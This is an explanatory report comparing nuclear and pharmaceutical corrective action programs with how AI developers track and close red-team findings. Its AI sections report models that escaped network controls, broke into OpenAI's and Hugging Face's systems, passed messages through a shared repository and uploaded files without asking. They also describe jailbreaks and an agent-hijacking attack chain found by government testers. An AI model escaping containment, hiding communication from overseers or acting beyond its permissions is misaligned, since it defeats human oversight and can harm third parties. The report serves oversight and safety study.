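*Prioritizing Inspections using ML* (Mishkin, Vasquez and colleagues, 2023) described plans to compare two ways of grouping text by topic for the US nuclear regulator, the NRC. The NRC is now working with French and German nuclear safety organisations on using language software in oversight. The American part of that work includes classifying the written accounts in event reports.

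For spotting trends, consistency may matter more than accuracy. Software that misses a fifth of the reports of wrongly fitted parts every month will still show when the number of reports doubles. It can also apply one set of codes to years of old reports, which EPRI says used to cost too much. But software trained on its own output can repeat its mistakes, so EPRI advises plants to keep machine-coded reports out of later training data unless somebody has reviewed them.

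A software update can also create a false trend. The third utility in the table at first gave each report its five most likely codes, and later versions of its software let the number vary. If a plant made that change between one month and the next, the counts for many codes could fall even though the plant had not improved.

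## Do these systems prevent repeat failures, and how do they break down?

American reactors have become safer during the decades that corrective action programs have been standard, but nobody has shown how much of the improvement the programs caused. The best measure is probably the number of accident precursors, which are events or equipment faults that bring a plant measurably closer to damaging its reactor core, such as losing outside power or finding that a backup pump does not work. In their 2026 case for cutting inspections, NRC staff reported that the yearly number of precursors had fallen by about 60 percent over 25 years. Sudden reactor shutdowns since 2020 have averaged roughly half their level in the early 2000s, despite a slight recent rise. Both declines are essentially the same when measured per operating reactor, so plant closures don't explain them.

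The staff credit several causes, including plant modifications, better maintenance, more backup equipment and fewer single components whose failure could cause trouble. Corrective action programs probably led to some of these changes. For example, an engineer who traces a shutdown to one unreliable relay may well recommend installing a second. But plants also modify equipment for other reasons, such as saving money.

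The precursor count also measures risk and not just failures. A broken pump matters less once the plant has a spare, so the count can fall even if pumps break as often as before. And it doesn't separate first-time failures from the repeats that a corrective action program is supposed to stop.

Criterion XVI applies to every operating power reactor, so, as with the NRC's team inspection, there is no comparison group. No published study seems to have solved this problem. Comparing plants with strong and weak programs would not show whether the programs prevent repeat failures, because a plant with a strong program probably also has good managers and enough money, and would have fewer failures anyway. Individual failures can still show where the programs break down, though not how often they work.

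### Davis-Besse

The cooling water at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio contains boric acid, which helps control the nuclear reaction. A thick steel lid covers the reactor vessel, and dozens of metal tubes called nozzles pass through it for the control rods. When the water leaks, it flashes to steam and leaves boric acid behind. Dry boric acid does little harm to hot steel, but a wet solution can eat through it quickly, at about 4 inches a year in some tests.

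On March 5, 2002, workers had just finished machining a cracked nozzle in a reactor's lid when the nozzle tipped sideways. The more than 6 inches of steel around it should have made this impossible. Beside the nozzle they found a cavity of 20 to 30 square inches, where acid had eaten through the full 6.63 inches of the lid, down to a thin stainless steel liner. For some time the liner had been holding back the reactor's pressure there, although it was designed only to prevent corrosion.

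Plant staff had recorded boric acid on the lid in each of the three previous refuelling outages. The table is based on the report of the investigation that followed, NRC's *Davis-Besse Reactor Vessel Head Degradation Lessons-Learned Task Force Report*.

| Outage | What staff found | What the plant did | Step that failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1996 | Rust-coloured deposits near one nozzle, with only 50 to 60 percent of the lid open to inspection | Left some deposits in place, and closed the report nearly three years later, partly on the assumption that dry acid would not corrode the lid | Extent of condition |
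| 1998 | More deposits, a larger share of them red or brown | Blamed old leaks from joints above the lid | Cause |
| 2000 | About 15 gallons of red-brown deposits that had run out from under the lid's insulation, and more still on the lid | Washed the lid, left deposits near the centre and restarted the reactor | Verification |

The deposits could have come from leaking flanges, which are bolted joints above the lid, or from a leaking nozzle. The flanges had leaked for years, and staff considered this a nuisance. A nozzle leak was far more serious, because the plant's licence prohibited running the reactor with any leak through its pressure boundary. In the 1996 report, an engineer wrote that it was hard to tell which was responsible. But staff found no flange leaks that year and only minor ones in 1998, while the deposits kept growing, which should have led them to suspect the nozzles.

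The colour was another clue, since red or brown deposits meant steel was corroding. In 2000 the deposits were so thick that the inspection camera got stuck in them. Staff also noted that flange G9 was probably leaking, because there was boric acid below it but none on its sides. G9 sits directly above the nozzle where workers later found the cavity. The task force found no sign that anyone had explicitly considered whether the nozzle itself was leaking.

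Better access to the lid might have settled the question. In 1990 the plant planned to cut large openings in the structure around the lid, but it cancelled the work two years later because cameras and cleaning seemed adequate. It revived the plan in 1994 and then deferred it at least 11 times, mainly because of cost.

### A warning from another part of the plant

Davis-Besse had already received a clear warning. In 1998, boric acid leaking from a valve destroyed one of its nuts and dissolved 93 percent of another and 30 percent of a third. The NRC cited the plant for a violation, and the plant's corrective actions included an hour of training on boric acid. The training covered the signs of corrosion and ended with a test that included a question on them. Some of the people who later worked on the lid missed the training, and others took it but still did not understand what the red-brown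 deposits meant. The plant could truthfully record the training as complete, but this did not show that staff would recognise the next case.

The leak also showed up elsewhere in the building. Boric acid clogged the air coolers, and workers cleaned them 28 times between November 1998 and May 2001. The engineer in charge began planning each cleaning as soon as the last one ended. Staff normally changed the filters on the radiation monitors once a month, but sometimes had to change them every day. In 1999 a laboratory found fine iron oxide on the filters and suggested that it came from a very small steam leak.

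The plant responded by installing large air filters, moving the points where the monitors drew their samples and bypassing one of the clogged parts. These corrections addressed only the immediate problem, and some probably made the monitors worse at detecting leaks, which was their purpose. One condition report in 2001 discussed a plan to find the leak, but it contained no action that anyone had to track to closure.

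### Why nobody stopped it

The task force concluded that the damage was preventable, and gave three reasons why nobody had prevented it:

- The NRC, the plant and the industry had not adequately followed up experience with similar leaks and corrosion.
- The plant had not made sure that safety problems got enough attention.
- The NRC had not put together what it already knew about the plant.

The NRC's resident inspector knew in 2000 that staff had found boric acid on the lid. He didn't think it was significant and did not tell his supervisor, partly because he had reviewed the plant's boric acid program after the valve failure and thought well of it. The NRC never checked whether the plant had effectively carried out the corrective actions for that failure, although its own procedure called for this.

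In 2001 an NRC team inspected the corrective action program, choosing which problems to study from a list of abbreviated descriptions. The entry for the 15 gallons mentioned leakage from some openings but left out the amount, the colour and the photographs attached to the full report. The team did not choose that problem.

The agency considered Davis-Besse a good performer and sent its people to plants with worse records. In 1999, when the coolers and filters were at their worst, it spent 1,422 inspection hours there, compared with an average of 2,558 at similar sites in the region.

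The NRC then ordered all plants with vulnerable lids to inspect them. According to the NRC's *Significant Improvements Resulting from Implementation of the Davis-Besse Lessons Learned Task Force*, some plants found and repaired small cracks, but none had significant leaks or large deposits. This is fairly good evidence that the industry had this problem under control, though it took an order from the regulator. The agency also reviewed how it had acted on lessons from earlier incidents and found that it needed a central, rigorous process for tracking and closing out its own actions.

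In 2026 NRC staff proposed spending fewer inspection hours on boric acid corrosion, citing industry performance and a survey. This may be reasonable after twenty years of better results. But the NRC also cancelled its special procedure for boric acid programs in September 2001 because inspectors rarely used it, and workers found the cavity less than six months later.

### The NIST reactor

Davis-Besse's staff wrote many reports but drew the wrong conclusions from them, while at a research reactor in Maryland hardly anyone wrote reports. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's measurement laboratory, uses this reactor to produce neutrons for scientists. On February 3, 2021, one of the reactor's 30 fuel elements partly melted during startup. Operators had not latched it in place, and it had shifted to where it got too little cooling water.

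The radiation dose outside was below 0.5 millirem, compared with a yearly public limit of 100 (NRC Office of the Inspector General, *Special Inquiry into the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's Oversight*, 2023), but the reactor stayed shut for more than two years.

The operators who checked the latches a month earlier had worked from memory and turned the tool the wrong way. One had never been trained in the check, and the other had done it only once, more than two years before. Operators had found unlatched elements before, in eight years between 1981 and 2009. *U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission Special Inspection Report No. 05000184/2022201* (2022) found little or no documentation of most of these cases. NIST's own investigation discussed only two of the cases.

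NIST had a corrective action program, although the NRC does not require research and test reactors to have the kind required of power plants. The inspectors found seven open items in the program, all from a period of about a year. They considered the lack of an effective program a significant cause of the accident. NIST's investigation had not mentioned this cause.

In 2012 a team from the International Atomic Energy Agency recommended that NIST develop a corrective action program and update its procedures and training. NIST's audit committee recommended a formal corrective action program again in March 2019 and warned of complacency that October.

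NRC inspectors read the committee's reports every year and generally wrote that NIST had responded or was responding to them. They also reviewed refuelling logs for a period in which operators had noted partially latched elements four times. But in the five years before the accident, they never watched a latch check. One NRC official told the NRC Office of the Inspector General that the procedure required operators to line up a mark that did not exist. Reading the procedure without watching operators follow it was unlikely to reveal this.

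### How a small organisation rebuilt its program

In 2022 NIST agreed to an NRC order that required, among other things, a new system for identifying and resolving problems. NCNR, the NIST centre that runs the reactor, called the old program "both ineffective and poorly implemented" in slides for other research reactors. Staff had come to see it as a paperwork exercise at best and a way for managers to punish them at worst.

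The centre lacked the resources for a program on the scale of a power plant's, so it sorted problems into four levels, each with a set sequence of work. Staff record the facts, evaluate the problem, fix it, check the fix and document the result. More serious problems get a deeper investigation, but most problems do not need a full root cause analysis. Fixed triggers are meant to determine the level, with as little room for opinion as possible.

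The centre also tries to avoid making the person who finds a problem responsible for fixing it. At Davis-Besse, where the engineering staff fell from 218 to 123 in ten years, people told the NRC task force that some problems never entered the program because whoever reported one often got the job of solving it.

The new program soon had the opposite problem. The centre wanted people to report as much as was reasonable, and the number of entries threatened to overwhelm it. Staff also lacked experience in analysing causes and writing criteria for closing issues, which caused delays.

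An outside team assessed the reactor's safety culture and nine supporting programs in the first half of 2023. The team rated three programs marginally effective and six not effective, largely because most were new or unfinished (*Independent Third-Party Nuclear Safety Culture Assessment*, 2023). It advised the centre to enforce a single reporting threshold, make reports easier to file and set up a board to review corrective actions.

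The NRC had already approved the restart that March. The American Nuclear Society's *NRC approves restart of NIST test reactor* reports that the NRC based its approval on NIST's review of the cause and on corrective actions NIST had taken or committed to take. Waiting for proof that the new program worked would have been hard, since a program needs some time in use before anyone can judge it. But without that proof, the NRC had to rely partly on promises from an organisation that had been slow to act on its own audits.

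### Philips Respironics and Emergent BioSolutions

Philips Respironics makes ventilators and sleep apnoea machines. Many contained a sound-deadening foam that could break down into particles and gases, which patients might inhale. After inspecting its Pennsylvania factory in 2021, FDA investigators wrote that the company had known about problems with the foam since about 2015. They also reported that a keyword search had found more than 222,000 complaints since 2008 containing words such as "foam", "particles" and "black".

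That number surely includes many complaints about other problems, but even if only one in a hundred concerned crumbling foam, there would have been more than 2,000. FDA faulted the company for not opening a formal CAPA sooner, and the recall did not begin until June 2021. The process failed near the start because nobody grouped the complaints into a single problem and assigned it an owner.

In early 2021, Emergent BioSolutions was making ingredients for both the Johnson & Johnson and AstraZeneca covid vaccines at its Baltimore factory when virus from the AstraZeneca vaccine contaminated a batch for Johnson & Johnson. Testing caught the bad batch, so the correction was easy. It was harder to determine how the virus had got there and whether it had reached anything else.

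The FDA inspected the factory that April and found that Emergent had not thoroughly reviewed its workers' movements as a possible source of the contamination. The agency found no assurance that other batches were uncontaminated. Emergent could not establish the extent of the problem without fully examining this plausible route between the two products.

FDA publishes yearly counts of the faults its investigators cite, and inadequate CAPA procedures have long been among the most common for device makers. Investigators used to review CAPA in every routine inspection, so they had more chances to find fault with it than with other areas, and the high count doesn't show that CAPA is the weakest part of most firms. A citation for a missing signature on a procedure can also count the same as one for years of ignored complaints. Investigators may now skip the CAPA files, so a fall in CAPA citations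 after February 2026 might only mean that they opened fewer of them.

### Closing the report but not the problem

Davis-Besse closed some reports based on promises of future work. In 1993 the industry had assured the NRC that plants would notice leaking nozzles before a lid was badly damaged. Davis-Besse closed its own tracking item on the subject by stating that it would do proper visual inspections at the next outage. In March 1994 an engineer filed a report saying that this closure might be wrong. The plant closed his report within two months, arguing that its existing inspections were good enough and that the NRC had recommended better ones but not required them.

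Problems can also go unresolved when staff close one record by citing another. In 2000 an engineer at Davis-Besse began a corrosion checklist for the reactor lid and recommended a detailed inspection. Nobody finished the checklist. One engineer later explained that the results would go into the condition reports instead, but those reports did not evaluate the corrosion either. Staff also received a report of cracked nozzles at the Oconee plant in South Carolina, but they did not address it until after they found the cavity in their own reactor lid. They then cited an NRC bulletin that the agency had issued because of Davis-Besse.

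It would help to have a rule that, before anyone closes a report by reference to a second one, they check that the second is still open, addresses the same question and has an owner.

Low rankings can be just as hard to undo. Davis-Besse treated cleaning the lid as routine decontamination, so for years the work usually had no detailed instructions. The plant also classed some significant problems as routine. A low-ranked problem gets little investigation, so nobody is likely to find the evidence that would raise its rank, and the first guess stands until something breaks.

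Backlogs make all of this worse, and a small imbalance can create them. Suppose a plant receives 44 reports a week and has enough staff to resolve 40 properly. After a year it has 208 unresolved reports, or more than five weeks of work. Managers can hire people, reduce the work done on each report or accept fewer reports. If they only demand a smaller backlog, staff will be tempted to close reports without resolving them.

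### Should plants accept fewer reports?

In its dispute with the NRC over minor problems, the industry argued that trivial entries take time away from serious ones. The Davis-Besse case partly supports this. Staff had reported the boric acid in three consecutive outages, so a fourth report would probably have added little. The plant lacked an engineer with the time and authority to find the acid's source. The NRC task force also accepted that a visiting team could not read the full description of every report when a plant produces thousands a year.

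The NIST case is the better argument for a low threshold for recording events. Each time operators found an unlatched element and latched it again, the event probably looked minor, but a proper record of eight years with such events would have been hard to dismiss.

Screening partly reconciles the two positions, because a report can take two minutes to write and never lead to a root cause analysis. But the report has to include the details someone would need later. "Red-brown, 15 gallons, worse on the east side" is only a few words longer than "boric acid leakage", and an inspector skimming a list would be much more likely to stop at the detailed description.

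Somebody still has to read the reports that a low threshold brings in, and they nearly overwhelmed NIST's rebuilt program even with four levels. An AI developer with automated red-teaming could have the same problem within a day if its software filed every successful rewording of a prompt as a new finding. Grouping those entries would save a lot of reading, as long as the developer kept a count and the original examples for each group.

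People also have to believe that reporting is worth the effort. At NIST, most staff did not use the old program and took concerns to their managers instead. They told NRC inspectors that they were willing to speak up, but that getting anything resolved was arduous and they did not always hear the outcome. Lowering the reporting threshold would not have helped much until concerns were easier to resolve and staff were told the results.

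## What do AI developers do with test findings now?

AI developers fix many of the weaknesses that testers report, but an outsider can rarely follow one finding from discovery to closure. No developer appears to publish a list of findings with the rank, owner and status of each. Nuclear plants don't publish all their condition reports either, but NRC inspectors can read them. No American agency has a comparable right to inspect an AI developer's files.

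What the public learns depends largely on who found the problem. The toxic gas recipe written as a scene in a play could reach a developer by any of these routes:

| Who finds it | Where the report goes | What the public can usually learn |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's own red team | Internal safety staff | An overall result in the report published with the model |
| An outside evaluator under contract | The same staff | A summary in that report, sometimes with one from the evaluator |
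| A government institute | The developer's engineers | An occasional account of the joint work |
| A participant in a bug bounty, which pays for reported flaws | A private program | Nothing, unless the developer consents |
| An independent researcher | An email address, a feedback button or an open program | Whatever the researcher decides to publish |

### What system cards and risk reports contain

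Developers publish most of their test results in system cards, technical reports that accompany new models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, dated September 1, is organised by area of risk, such as biological weapons, hacking and the model's own behaviour. The card for the next version, released in November, has much the same headings, judging by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's review, *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026).

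In the September summary, Anthropic writes that it found no evidence of a "critical severity jailbreak" for Fable 5.1. A jailbreak is a technique for getting past a model's safeguards. The statement implies that Anthropic ranks jailbreaks by severity and found none at the top rank, but it doesn't specify how many less serious ones testers found or what happened to them.

Test findings can still change a developer's overall risk estimate. Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment (a model acting against its developer's intentions) from "very low" to "low" because recent disclosures about models' behaviour in hacking tests had made the company less certain. Similarly, several minor reports can lead a nuclear plant to open a new, more serious one.

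Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) sets out an argument in numbered claims, one of which is that the expected harm from known misalignment is low. This resembles a "use-as-is" decision, in which a plant justifies leaving a faulty part in place, except that Anthropic's claim covers a whole class of known behaviour. The company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to represent the public interest, could have asked for an outside review of the report but had not, according to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report*.

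OpenAI and Google DeepMind also publish cards for their models, and both measure dangerous abilities against thresholds they wrote down in advance. These thresholds give a test result a clear consequence. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* explains that when the company concluded its Astra model had reached the "Critical" level for hacking, its own rules required stronger safeguards. No such threshold covers the play about toxic gas, so someone has to decide how much it matters.

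Outsiders can therefore see ranking more easily than the other steps that a corrective action program records. OpenAI has described retesting for some findings, but none of the three companies appears to report routinely who is responsible for a finding, whether anyone retested it, or when it was closed.

### OpenAI and the government institutes

The best public record of finding, fixing and retesting is OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025). It describes two quite different exercises from the company's work that year with the American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI).

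The American institute tested ChatGPT Agent, a product that can operate a computer for its user, and found two security weaknesses. Under certain conditions, an attacker could have taken control of the computer systems the agent could access in that session and impersonated the user on other websites. The institute's demonstration of this attack worked about half the time. The institute reported the weaknesses immediately, and OpenAI fixed them within one business day.

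CAISI at first thought the weaknesses were useless to an attacker because other protections stood in the way. After further analysis, it found that an attacker could get past those protections by combining the weaknesses with a different kind of attack. A low initial ranking could easily have stopped further analysis, as it did for years with the boric acid at Davis-Besse.

One business day is fast, but it is the time to a fix, not to a verified closure. OpenAI's account does not mention a retest by the institute or a search for the same weaknesses in other products. A retest would have needed several attempts, because an attack that works half the time has a 50% chance of failing on a single try even without a fix.

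The British work included retesting. From May 2025 until the release of GPT-5 that August, the UK institute attacked OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse, OpenAI strengthened them, and the institute attacked again. The two teams met roughly once a week. The institute submitted more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports, which OpenAI dealt with in three ways:

- It changed the product, for example by closing gaps through which harmful material could pass without any check.
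- It corrected how it enforced its usage policies.
- It gave further training to its classifiers, the smaller models that watch for dangerous requests and answers.

The testers had help that a real attacker would lack. OpenAI gave them unreleased prototypes, versions of its models with some safeguards removed, and the reasoning of the models that monitor conversations. It also turned off the system that bans suspicious accounts. This let the institute look for causes as well as bad answers.

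By the end, the institute judged the safeguards substantially stronger. It could still find attacks that worked across many requests and evaded the whole system, but these took sophisticated techniques and set off many warnings. This judgment is useful evidence because the same people who found the weaknesses kept trying new attacks. OpenAI did not publish the exact number of reports, how long each fix took, or how many reports remained open when GPT-5 was released.

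### Bounties and independent reports

Researchers without such a partnership have a harder time. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, argue that developers offer few safe ways to report a jailbreak, impose overly broad confidentiality terms, and grade the severity of flaws in their own models. Both have a stake in the issue, since Barton-Cooper has reported jailbreaks and Gleave runs FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for several developers. Much of their evidence is their own experience, though the bounty programs' published terms support the point about confidentiality.

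The channels differ by company and even by subject:

| Developer | Channel for jailbreaks | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, weapons-related | Bug bounty | Selected participants, who sign a confidentiality agreement |
| Anthropic, hacking with Fable 5 | Open program, unpaid | No confidentiality agreement; the researcher may publish once the timing is agreed |
| OpenAI, weapons-related | Bug bounty | Selected participants, who sign a confidentiality agreement |
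| Google DeepMind | Feedback buttons and a legal form in the product | No promise of action |
| SpaceXAI, formerly xAI | An email address | None stated |

In October 2025, Barton-Cooper wrote to the xAI address about a jailbreak that worked across many harmful requests, and included redacted evidence that the model had given instructions for a chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply. A nuclear plant that treated a condition report this way would have failed at the first step, screening the report.

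Google argues that a disclosure program is the wrong tool because fixing jailbreaks takes long-term work across several disciplines. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks after a few examples. Even if Google is right, it could still need an intake channel. A plant logs a slow valve the night staff find it, even though the new maintenance schedule may take months. The thumbs-down button in Google's product lets users label an answer as unsafe but gives them no place to describe the method that produced it, which an engineer would need to find the cause.

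The number of reports is a difficulty, though. One study found tens to hundreds of broadly effective jailbreaks in two of four leading models by combining simple public techniques. A developer could record these as hundreds of findings or as one.

### Who grades the severity?

Developers usually grade the severity of jailbreaks against criteria that the person reporting them cannot see. The same flaw may be ranked most serious at one company and get little attention at another. Developers also like to announce that a model withstood outside attack, so a high severity grade can embarrass them. Gleave reports that despite his organisation's standing, developers listen to its findings but dispute their severity, choose their own deadlines and do not promise to act.

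Nuclear plants and drug makers also grade their own problems, but they follow written procedures that inspectors can read, and an inspector who disagrees with a ranking can record it as a violation. A bounty participant whose report gets a low grade generally has nobody to appeal to.

Developers are moving closer to a common scale for hacking. Anthropic worked with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others to publish a Cyber Jailbreak Severity framework. It did so under pressure, after the US government shut down access to Fable 5 over an alleged hacking jailbreak days after the model's launch. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suspect that this pressure explains why Anthropic's hacking channel is open while its weapons channel is not. That may be part of the reason, but published instructions for a biological weapon are also harder to make harmless than a published software flaw, which the vendor can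 patch.

### Why developers keep findings private

The best reason for secrecy is that if a researcher publishes a working jailbreak before the developer has a fix, anyone can try it, and it may work on other companies' models too. Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept this but object to secrecy terms that last after the danger has passed. Anthropic's bounty, for example, bars participants from revealing even resolved jailbreaks outside the program without express consent.

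A permanent ban on disclosure can also reduce safety, because a participant who finds that the same jailbreak works on three companies' models may not be free to warn the other two. In nuclear terms, the confidentiality agreement makes it harder to check the extent of condition. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, has an arrangement for its members to share such information, but how much they use it is not public.

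Legal risk gives developers a less attractive reason not to write findings down. Legal scholars warned in 2024 that a written record of a model's dangers could later help someone prove negligence. The risk is no longer only theoretical, because OpenAI faces a class action over a security breach by its own models. Nuclear and pharmaceutical companies have the same incentive, but they are also subject to rules that make it an offence not to keep the record.

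### When models misbehave inside the company

In July 2026, during an internal hacking evaluation, OpenAI models got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet. They broke into parts of the company's research systems and into those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to a New York Times report, OpenAI had ignored staff concerns about security months earlier (cited by Duball in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, an article for a privacy professionals' association).

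OpenAI handled this breach as a security incident. It initially treated another case, involving a wiki, differently because that case looked like a research finding and had no security consequences for a third party, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*. The label mattered because a security team has set procedures for investigation and notice, while a research finding may wait until someone writes it up.

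OpenAI then created a procedure for such cases, which is described in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026). Any employee may flag suspected misbehaviour by a model, and safety and alignment staff assign the case to one of three tracks. OpenAI aims to publish a case within six business days if it is ready for disclosure and within twelve if it needs a minor investigation. Complex cases, generally those involving other companies, take longer. Employees who think a case should be public but are overruled can take it to senior leaders.

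This is the nearest public equivalent to the front end of a corrective action program. It has a low threshold for reporting, a screening step and deadlines. But the deadlines are for publishing the problem, and Fried and Sabin report none for fixing it or checking the fix.

The first six cases show why a deadline helps. The earliest dated from the previous October, about eleven months before OpenAI disclosed it. Some behaviors also recurred, and trending exists to catch such repetition. In two cases, in October and January, models uploaded material to public file-hosting services without asking the user. In another, models in supposedly separate training runs used an internal software repository as a message board, and the models in the July breach used it the same way.

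A later case got much further through the steps. On September 20, a model in training found a faulty setting in a network service and used it to send questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI's account, as summarised in 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report, gives the sequence:

1. The monitoring system detected the behaviour within 15 minutes.
2. A person began to look at it three minutes later.
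3. Staff stopped the work after two and a half hours.
4. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until October 1 while it looked for the cause.
5. It added blocks at two independent layers of the network.

The slowest part of the response came after a person had started looking. OpenAI now has a central control that can cut off a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. This would reduce the time it takes to stop a model, but not the time a person takes to decide.

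In both the July and September cases, models reached the internet through an ordinary internal service that was supposed to be harmless. A thorough extent-of-condition check after July would have covered every such service, but it is unclear how much of that work OpenAI had finished by September.

### OpenAI's review stages and safety cases

On November 18, OpenAI described its controls more fully in *Managing frontier AI risk*. The document divides a model's life into three stages, and a model must pass a safety review to move to the next one. The review covers both the model and the safeguards around it.

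| Stage | Who uses the model | Main protections |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Researchers, in an isolated environment | Isolation and monitoring |
| Internal deployment | Employees doing ordinary work | The model's training, classifiers and monitoring |
| External deployment | The public | The model's training, classifiers and later investigation of misuse |

日本時事新聞 reports that OpenAI may stop training or withhold a model if the evidence falls short of its standard. Before a public release, staff also review the warnings that monitoring produced while employees were using the model. Nuclear plants similarly review open items before loading fuel, but OpenAI's staff look for changes in the model's behaviour, so an individual warning could remain unresolved.

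Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends what safeguards a model needs and may examine the decisions at each stage. The company's leaders can approve or reject its advice, and a board committee oversees them. A drug company's quality unit has more formal power, since it can reject a batch itself.

OpenAI also wants to write safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September, proposes that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward. OpenAI calls full safety cases an aspiration and doubts that they can yet be as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of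 ability brings behaviour that nobody predicted.

A safety case could make it harder to close a finding without resolving it. If the case for a model relies on the claim that it refuses requests for toxic gas recipes, the play contradicts that claim, and somebody has to fix the model or the argument. But this works only if people revisit the argument when there is a new finding. A case that staff write once and file away would have the same weakness as Davis-Besse's promise of better inspections.

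Outsiders may soon see more of this process. In November, OpenAI began placing assessors from Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce inside the company to examine its models, safeguards and monitoring. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes rules for settling disputes and publishing results.

### The White House commitments

In September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX (which owns xAI) signed a voluntary agreement with President Trump on internal controls and outside audits. Trump called it "morally binding", but Duball reports that the White House announced no means of enforcing it.

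According to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026), each of the companies agreed to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a timetable for technical safety controls by December 31, 2026. By January 31, 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee that reviews compliance.

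A company may hire its auditor a month before it has the standards to audit against, which is a little awkward. This could be useful if the auditor helps find gaps in the drafts, but an auditor who helps write the standards is then less independent when checking them. The auditors also have no deadline for finishing. The published commitments do not mention test findings, so an auditor could check that a monitoring team exists without reviewing any closed findings. Whether audits cover closed findings will depend on the contracts.

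### What the law requires

The laws on advanced AI mostly set detailed rules for incidents but only general ones for test findings. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is one company's attempt to satisfy several of these laws together, and it cites the voluntary standard ISO/IEC 42001 as an influence.

| Rule | Incidents | Test findings | Must anyone verify closure? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Track, document and report serious ones, with possible corrective measures | Document adversarial testing, and assess and mitigate serious risks | Not for individual findings |
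| EU general-purpose AI code of practice, a voluntary way to comply with the Act | Report by set deadlines, analyse the cause and send updates until resolved | Use the results in a risk assessment and report to the EU's AI Office | Not for individual findings, though developers must assess their safeguards |
| California's SB 53 | Report critical ones within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life | Publish summaries of assessments of catastrophic risk | No |
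| New York's RAISE Act, from January 1, 2027 | Report critical ones within 72 hours | Publish a safety framework, much as in California | No |
| ISO/IEC 42001, clause 10.2, voluntary | Correct those that breach a requirement | The same | Yes, by reviewing whether the corrective action was effective |

Under the EU code, the reporting deadline depends on the harm. According to The Next Web, developers have five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach and fifteen to report certain other serious harms, counted from when they become aware of the incident. OpenAI signed the code and later complained that the industry lacked a clear standard for reporting misalignment. The complaint is partly fair, because misbehavior during training that doesn't seriously harm anyone may not meet the code's definition of a serious incident.

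Under SB 53, a model that deceives its developer to get around controls can count as a critical safety incident if the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe, but not if it happens in an evaluation designed to elicit such behaviour. The exception is sensible, because developers might run fewer of these evaluations if they had to report the deception they found to the state. But it also means the state may never learn whether the developer fixed the problem.

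The California law comes closer to a corrective action program in its protection for employees. Large developers must have an anonymous channel for staff who believe the company's activities pose a catastrophic danger, and must send whoever made the report monthly updates on the investigation and any action taken. NRC inspectors ask plant workers about the same kind of feedback. The California channel would not cover an ordinary jailbreak, though.

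The EU AI Act's general duty of corrective action applies to providers of "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants. If such a system does not conform to the Act, the provider must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it. A general-purpose chat model is not high-risk merely because it is powerful.

Clause 10.2 of ISO/IEC 42001 comes closest to the older industries' rules. An organisation that finds a nonconformity must correct it, consider whether to remove the cause, and look for similar problems elsewhere. Unlike Criterion XVI, the clause also requires a review of whether any corrective action worked. The organisation must keep records of all these steps. A firm can follow the standard without certification, and a certificate covers the firm's management system, not the safety of a particular model.

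The clause also applies only when something fails to meet a requirement, and developers write many of those requirements themselves. If the company's policy forbids instructions for making toxic gas in any form, the play is a nonconformity and the whole sequence applies. If the policy requires only that the model refuse 99 percent of a fixed set of test prompts, and the play is not among them, the model still conforms.

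## How can anyone tell that a fix to an AI model worked?

When mechanics fit a new spring in the slow valve, they time it again and compare the result with the written limit of 10 seconds. If it closes in 6 seconds, that one test is good evidence that the repair worked, because the valve will almost certainly take about 6 seconds tomorrow too. According to Power Magazine, plants run in-service tests on valves and pumps to be confident that each component will stay operable until the next test.

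One measurement may not be enough to check even a valve. In Generic Letter 89-10, the NRC advised plants that timing a motor-operated valve did not adequately verify that its switch settings would let it do its job.

A retrained model is harder to check than the valve. Its answer to the same prompt can vary from run to run, and somebody has to judge whether each answer is a failure, whereas the mechanics could time the valve with a stopwatch. And while nobody is trying to make the valve stick, some of the model's users will search for new ways to get the toxic gas recipe.

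### How many retests are enough?

A single retest can mislead. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) compared 20 answers to each prompt from Llama 3.1 8B, a small, older model. A randomly chosen answer agreed with the majority for only 92.5 percent of prompts. Requiring only that most answers be refusals is also too lenient a standard for closing a finding, since a model that gave a harmful answer 8 times in 20 would pass.

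Suppose testers run 100 independent retests and see no failures. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of this is (1 − p)^100. The 95 percent upper bound is the rate at which that chance falls to 5 percent. For n clean retests it is:

1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

| Clean retests | Upper bound on the failure rate | Chance that 100 independent attempts succeed at least once, if the rate is at the bound |
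|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26 percent | Almost 100 percent |
| 100 | 3 percent | 95 percent |
| 300 | 1 percent | 63 percent |
| 3,000 | 0.1 percent | 10 percent |

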